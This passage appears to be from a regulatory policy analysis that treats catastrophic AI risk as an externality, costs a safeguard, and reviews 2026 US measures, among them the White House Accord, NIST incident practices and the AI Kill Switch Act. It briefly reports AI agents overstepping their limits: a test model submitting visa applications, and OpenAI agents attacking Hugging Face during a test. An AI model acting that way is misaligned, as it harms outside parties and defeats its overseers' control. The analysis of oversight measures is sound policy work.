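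> Developers of frontier AI models decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, but other people would bear most of the harm, which makes it an externality. We estimate that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and that the developer could lose at most $50 billion. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year would, if it works, halve an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, saving society $500 million a year and the developer $25 million. The developer has not installed it, and none of its voluntary safety commitments covers it, so our baseline assumes that the developer will not install it. The people at risk cannot solve the problem by bargaining, because there are hundreds of millions of them and most have no dealings with the developer. Lawsuits cannot solve it, because courts can collect only what the developer has, and antitrust enforcement would not change the developer's share of the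 loss. State laws require safety plans and incident reports but not this safeguard, and people in every state can use the model. We put the chance that the safeguard works at 60 per cent, which gives an expected net benefit of $200 million a year before enforcement costs. That benefit disappears if the chance is below 20 per cent. We will test the safeguard during the first year and propose to repeal this rule if it fails.

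The claim most open to challenge is probably the estimate of a 1-in-1,000 annual risk, because nobody can check it against experience. An agency could strengthen it by giving the break-even risk, which is the annual risk above which the rule is worth its cost. If the safeguard has a 60 per cent chance of working, the break-even risk is about 1 in 3,000. Reviewers could then debate whether the risk exceeds that level without agreeing on an exact figure.

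### How the alternatives change

If the lead diagnosis changes, so does the evidence that the agency needs, and much of the list of alternatives changes with it.

| Lead diagnosis | What the agency must show | More lenient option | Preferred option | Stricter option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaid harm | The developer would bear too little of the loss | Compulsory catastrophe insurance | The safeguard, or another that passes the same test | The safeguard plus a licence to publish weights |
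| Unequal information | Developers know of dangers that officials or insurers do not | Voluntary tests and ratings | Confidential reports with outside checks | Government testing before release |
| Underfunded research | Valuable projects have no funder | A prize for a working method | Grants that require publication | A compulsory levy to pay for grants |
| Races | Developers would take more care if rivals did | Public certificates of compliance | The safeguard, with one compliance date for all | A minimum wait before release |

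Only the diagnoses of unpaid harm and races lead to a requirement to install the safeguard. Under the information diagnosis, the agency would have to explain why reports were not enough before requiring the safeguard. Under the research diagnosis, Congress would have to do most of the work by appropriating the money or authorising the levy.

Compliance dates should also depend on which market failure the rule addresses. If the problem is uncompensated harm, a later date may be sensible for a small developer with a less dangerous model. If the problem is a race, the small developer could use the extra time to overtake a careful rival, and the rival might then press for an exemption too.

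### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence.) As The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports, each company committed to four layers of control:

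1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep the model from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

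The Accord deals mainly with unequal information, and only inside the company. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a developer without the safeguard could pass if its weaker controls worked as planned. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so the problem of lenient auditors remains.

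There is also little to make a company keep its word. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the document imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more optimistic, because a public promise may allow the Federal Trade Commission to act against a company that breaks it. The threat of such action would deter a clear breach, such as never hiring an auditor. It would be a much weaker deterrent for a promise of "robust" controls, and Cato asks who would decide whether controls are robust.

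Cato also expects audits to help courts distinguish negligence from a true accident, and suggests that the Accord could become a legal custom that courts apply to companies that never signed it. Both effects would strengthen liability, but only up to what a developer could pay. However, a company might also use a favourable audit to defend itself.

The Accord could do more to address races. All six signatories accept the same four layers, but the audit reports go to each company's own board. In an assurance game, rivals would get the assurance they need if every auditor published whether the company had met a common standard. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination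 to slow development.

The Accord also does not cover companies that did not sign it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended the White House meeting without signing. The Accord provides no money for research, although its shared standards could become a public good if the companies publish them.

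If an agency later required audits, the Accord would reduce both the costs and the benefits that the agency could attribute to the rule at the six signatories, because they have already promised to pay for audits. The rule would add an agreed test, a qualified auditor and a penalty for evasion to what they promised. At other companies, the agency could count the full costs and benefits.

A rule requiring the safeguard would keep nearly all of its benefits, because the Accord does not mention any particular safeguard. If the Accord nevertheless gave a developer a 60 per cent chance of installing and keeping the safeguard, the rule's expected net gain would fall from $400 million to $160 million a year, because the developer would often have paid for the safeguard anyway. With enforcement costs of $20 million a year, the rule would stop being worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 95 per cent.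 An agency can therefore assume that developers will probably keep their voluntary promises and still justify the rule.

### The executive order of September 2026

Trump also signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September (The White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and calls for draft legislation within 60 days to define the new term, according to Crowell & Moring. The order doesn't address any of the four market failures, and it leaves the baseline unchanged because it doesn't require any developer to change its precautions.

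If Congress adopted a broad definition and attached safety duties to it, the duties might reach thousands of ordinary software companies. A very narrow definition might let a developer avoid the duties by arguing that its model fell just outside it.

### Reports, reviews and voluntary practices

In October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how government should handle AI. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force plans a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and its leaders told companies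 that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

This could reduce unequal information. But according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. It will ask the president's science advisers for a report on cyber, biological and control risks. If the advisers estimate how likely particular failures are, their report could give an agency better evidence for a statement of need.

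A separate order of 2 June created a voluntary process for reviewing the most capable models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Before release is the right time to look for irreversible dangers, but developers can decline to take part. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of the process were still confidential. Secrecy may keep test results from attackers, but it would also prevent the public from checking how much credit an agency gave these reviews in its baseline.

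On 16 October, NIST and two federal security agencies published the most specific federal guidance, ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The agencies recommend that developers limit what their agents can reach, test their controls and shutdown procedures, and start or resume training only when senior leaders judge the risk acceptable. They also recommend hiring outside auditors and sharing near misses with the government.

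These practices cover the kind of test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A court might also use them to decide what a careful developer would have done, and a regulator could turn the ones that work into a standard. Records of near misses might supply some of the data that courts would need for Weil's punitive damages, although developers would give those records to officials, not courts. Neither the practices nor these other uses would pay for a precaution that a developer finds unprofitable.

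The Justice Department's task force, announced on 5 November, will pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecution can deter some attackers, which lowers the baseline risk a little, but it does not change a developer's reason to refuse the safeguard.

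American officials have also sought an arrangement with China. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the planned emergency channel for AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November. At their summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement would not limit the pace of commercial development in either country.

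### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would go further than the Accord on information. The Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and focuses on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan is adding audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Those audits could support a later limit on pace by showing whether the danger behind Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait is real.

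The AI Kill Switch Act deals more directly with harm that developers would not pay for. Under the act, the Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A shutdown mechanism mainly makes a catastrophe smaller, so a developer that would lose everything either way has no financial reason to buy one. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $730 million for a full year of violations. If inspectors caught one violator in five, the expected penalty would be up to $146 million a year, enough to justify buying a $100 million mechanism.

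The bill has a serious gap, though. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured tests. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model and began in such a test, so the bill would probably not have covered it. The department would also have only 90 days to issue rules, which is as long as OIRA's review alone can take. It would probably have to write much of its analysis after the rule or rely on Congress's findings for the statement of need.

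| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it leaves | Baseline credit in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accord | Unequal information, and races slightly | Unpaid harm, research | Audits that six companies actually carry out |
| September order | None | All four | None |
| June review | Unequal information | Unpaid harm, research, races | Reviews that developers accept |
| Super Intelligence Force | Unequal information | Unpaid harm, research, races | Any warnings that companies already give |
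| October practices | Unequal information, and shared knowledge slightly | Unpaid harm, races | Practices that developers demonstrably follow |
| FRONTIER Act | Unequal information | Unpaid harm, research | None unless enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unpaid harm from released systems | Harm from internal tests, research | None unless enacted |

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a binding law would still face a likely veto. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president has said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an override needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By Lau and colleagues' seat count, this would take as many as 31 Republicans in the House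 and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat votes in favour. Wiblin thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and shutdown powers might attract that much support. Of these, only shutdown powers would address harm that AI developers do not pay for.

The future of state law is uncertain too. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law overrides some of them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also have barred new state duties in the areas it covers, but Trahan now wants to let more protective state laws stand. At a Washington panel on 1 December, even Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes broad federal pre-emption, wanted the federal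 government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). An agency proposing a disclosure or audit rule now should estimate the rule's benefits both with and without the state laws in force.
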